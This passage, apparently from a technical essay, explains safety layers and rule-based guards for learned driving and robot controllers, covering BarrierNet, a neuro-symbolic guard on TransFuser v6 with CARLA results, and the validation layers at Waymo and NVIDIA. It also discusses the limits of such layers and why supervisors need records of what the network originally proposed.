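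OptNet guarantees that its output satisfies the constraints in the layer, provided they can all hold at once, but the constraints themselves may be wrong. In one experiment, Amos and Kolter trained the layer on 9,000 solved four-by-four Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules. It learned most of the rules within three passes through the data and did much better on new puzzles than a convolutional network. Nobody chose the constraints it learned, so they aren't a form of human control. To use such a layer for safety, people have to set the constraints themselves and keep them fixed while training adjusts the rest.

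The calculation is also slow for large problems. Doubling the number of variables or constraints multiplies the work by about eight, and Amos and Kolter found the calculation practical for fewer than 1,000 variables, or far fewer in real time. This matters less for a car, whose output may be only a steering command and an acceleration.

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, let people fix the limit while the network learns how cautiously to approach it. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of driving to the car ahead. Its safety margin in metres is

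m = gap − 1.8 × speed.

A control barrier function turns this limit on the car's position and speed into a limit on its acceleration. It requires the rate of change of the margin m to be at least −pm, where p is a positive number. The margin can shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero and cannot shrink once it reaches zero.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres behind one travelling at 18, has a margin of 14 metres beyond a required gap of 1.8 seconds of travel. If the rear car accelerates at u, the margin changes at a rate of −2 − 1.8u. The limit lets the margin shrink at a rate of at most p times its current size. If p is 0.5, u can be at most 2.8 metres per second squared. If p is 0.1, the car has to brake slightly. BarrierNet learns to choose p from the scene, and in theory any positive value preserves the required gap. Training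 can also adjust p while the limit is active, because the permitted acceleration depends on it.

The guarantee requires exact equations of motion, a safe starting position, values of p that don't jump, and an available action that satisfies the limit. It also assumes continuous control, but a computer updates its commands at intervals. Xiao and colleagues found that, because of these intervals, BarrierNet sometimes dipped slightly below the 1.8-second limit in simulations of merging cars when the training examples lay right on that limit.

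In another simulation, the researchers trained robots to go around an obstacle with a 6-metre radius and then made the obstacle larger. BarrierNet and a fixed filter both avoided it, while an ordinary network hit it. BarrierNet also stayed closer to the example routes than the fixed filter did. These tests suited BarrierNet because the simulated robots moved exactly as its equations assumed.

### Adding rules to driving networks and robots

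Researchers now put similar limits on vision-language-action models. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier filters that enforce collision limits or rules about the meaning of a situation while a robot arm is running. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead applies barrier constraints while the model is generating the action, so in principle the model can adapt the rest of the movement to the limit.

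The most detailed recent test comes from driving. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, added five rules to TransFuser v6, a trained driving network, without changing its weights. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at high speed. Several of them first calculate the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

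v_stop = √(2 × braking rate × distance).

With 10 metres left and braking of 5 metres per second squared, v_stop is 10 metres per second. If the car is going faster than that, the rule requires it to brake, and the faster it is going, the harder it must brake. The guard then picks the allowed command closest to the network's proposal. If several rules apply, the guard follows the strictest one.

The evaluation used 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard on the same road, but one presents it with unfamiliar objects or an unfamiliar layout. The driving score measures progress along the route, with deductions for violations.

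| | Familiar hazards: network alone | With guard | Unfamiliar hazards: network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed successfully | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The guard helped most where the network was least reliable. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0 to 7.7 percent. However, the car drove too slowly on 92.0 percent of routes, up from 72.3 percent, and more routes ran out of time. The scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves, so small differences, such as the half-point gain in driving score, may reflect differences between the runs.

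This kind of guard can stop a bad plan but can't supply a better one. When the network planned a route into the oncoming lane, no allowed command remained, so the guard stopped the car. The simulator counted this as running out of time, but on a real road a car stopped in the wrong place could itself be a hazard.

In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a car follows a new plan only if a safe fallback trajectory will still exist at the next step, whatever other road users do within the limits the program assumes. Otherwise it follows the fallback it had already prepared. The car therefore always has a safe trajectory if it starts safely and the program doesn't underestimate where others can go. In practice, the program assumes that other road users obey traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who runs a red light.

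Other systems weigh risks against each other instead of setting a strict limit. Janssen and colleagues describe FusionAssurance, which balances obstacle avoidance against comfort, speed and staying close to the network's trajectory, much as UniAD's avoidance step does. A person can read and change these weights, but a large enough penalty on another term can outweigh a safety term.

### The checks at Waymo and NVIDIA

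Waymo's validation layer checks every proposed trajectory from the driving network against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo calls the layer independent and considers it essential for driving safely at scale.

Waymo said in August 2026 that the layer is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned check may be necessary for laws that depend on interpreting a scene, such as when to yield, but it can't offer the kind of guarantee that Alshiekh and colleagues prove for a shield. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car can't try again. This is a good reason to check a driving network, but the same concern applies to a learned checker.

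A second learned system is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Waymo's December 2025 post suggests the two are not fully separate, because the World Decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. Waymo hasn't published how often the validation layer intervenes, how many of those interventions are unnecessary, or how many dangerous trajectories it misses.

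NVIDIA's design runs a classical driving stack and a reasoning stack side by side, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's report on the September 2026 summit in Japan. Each stack generates a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates them and chooses one in real time. If the reasoning stack generates a dangerous trajectory, the car already has a complete alternative. The report doesn't describe how the arbitration layer compares the two, so it is unclear whether a person could predict or adjust the choice. If the car follows the classical trajectory, a reason written by the reasoning stack doesn't explain what the car did.

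### What the rules miss

A correct rule can still fail if its information is wrong. In the *Seaquest* experiment, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield received the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real car has to estimate comparable quantities. The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built gets most of its information from the network it is checking, so one perception error can mislead both. Radar partly remedies this. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, but the radar detected a solid object and the guard intervened. But radar can't detect whether a traffic light is red, and the red-light rule depends entirely on the network's own outputs.

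Many things people want from a driver, such as a sensible choice at the puddle in Elluswamy's example, can't be written as an inequality. Alshiekh and colleagues leave such choices to the learner and use rules only for requirements such as stopping at red lights. But even these requirements have exceptions. If an ambulance is stuck behind a car at a red light, a human driver might edge over the line to let it pass, while a guard that always applies the strictest rule would keep the car from moving.

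A wider safety margin prevents more accidents but also stops the car more often when nothing is wrong. On Bench2Drive, the guard lowered the share of routes that TransFuser v6 completed from 99.0 to 94.8 percent. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that driving scores treat a cautious stop too much like a crash. Their argument is reasonable for a single stop, but a robotaxi that often blocks a junction would provide poor service, and its operators would face pressure to loosen the rules.

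*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes switching between safety filters with different levels of caution according to confidence. The basic filter monitors how much room the car would have left if it started braking now, and mixes in some braking when that room gets too small. Every filter meets the same minimum safety condition, so the guarantee holds even if the level of caution is badly chosen, but only within the conditions the filters were designed for.

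Filters can also hide a planner's defects from the people supervising it. Motional's rule-based backups did this when they stopped the test car for a cyclist its planner had ignored. In the tray example, a network that proposes 2 centimetres and one that proposes 100 produce the same movement, so a supervisor watching the gripper couldn't tell them apart unless the filter failed.

Supervisors therefore need a record of what the network proposed as well as what the machine did. The λ in the safety layer is a convenient measure of how much the layer corrects, at 0.5 for the first network and 98.5 for the second. Dalal and colleagues used it to colour their simulated spaceship, which turned a deeper red the more the layer corrected it. The red appeared less often as training went on, so in that task the network did learn to avoid the walls itself. The guard on TransFuser v6 can also trace each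 correction to a rule, which gives engineers a list of situations to investigate or add to the training data.
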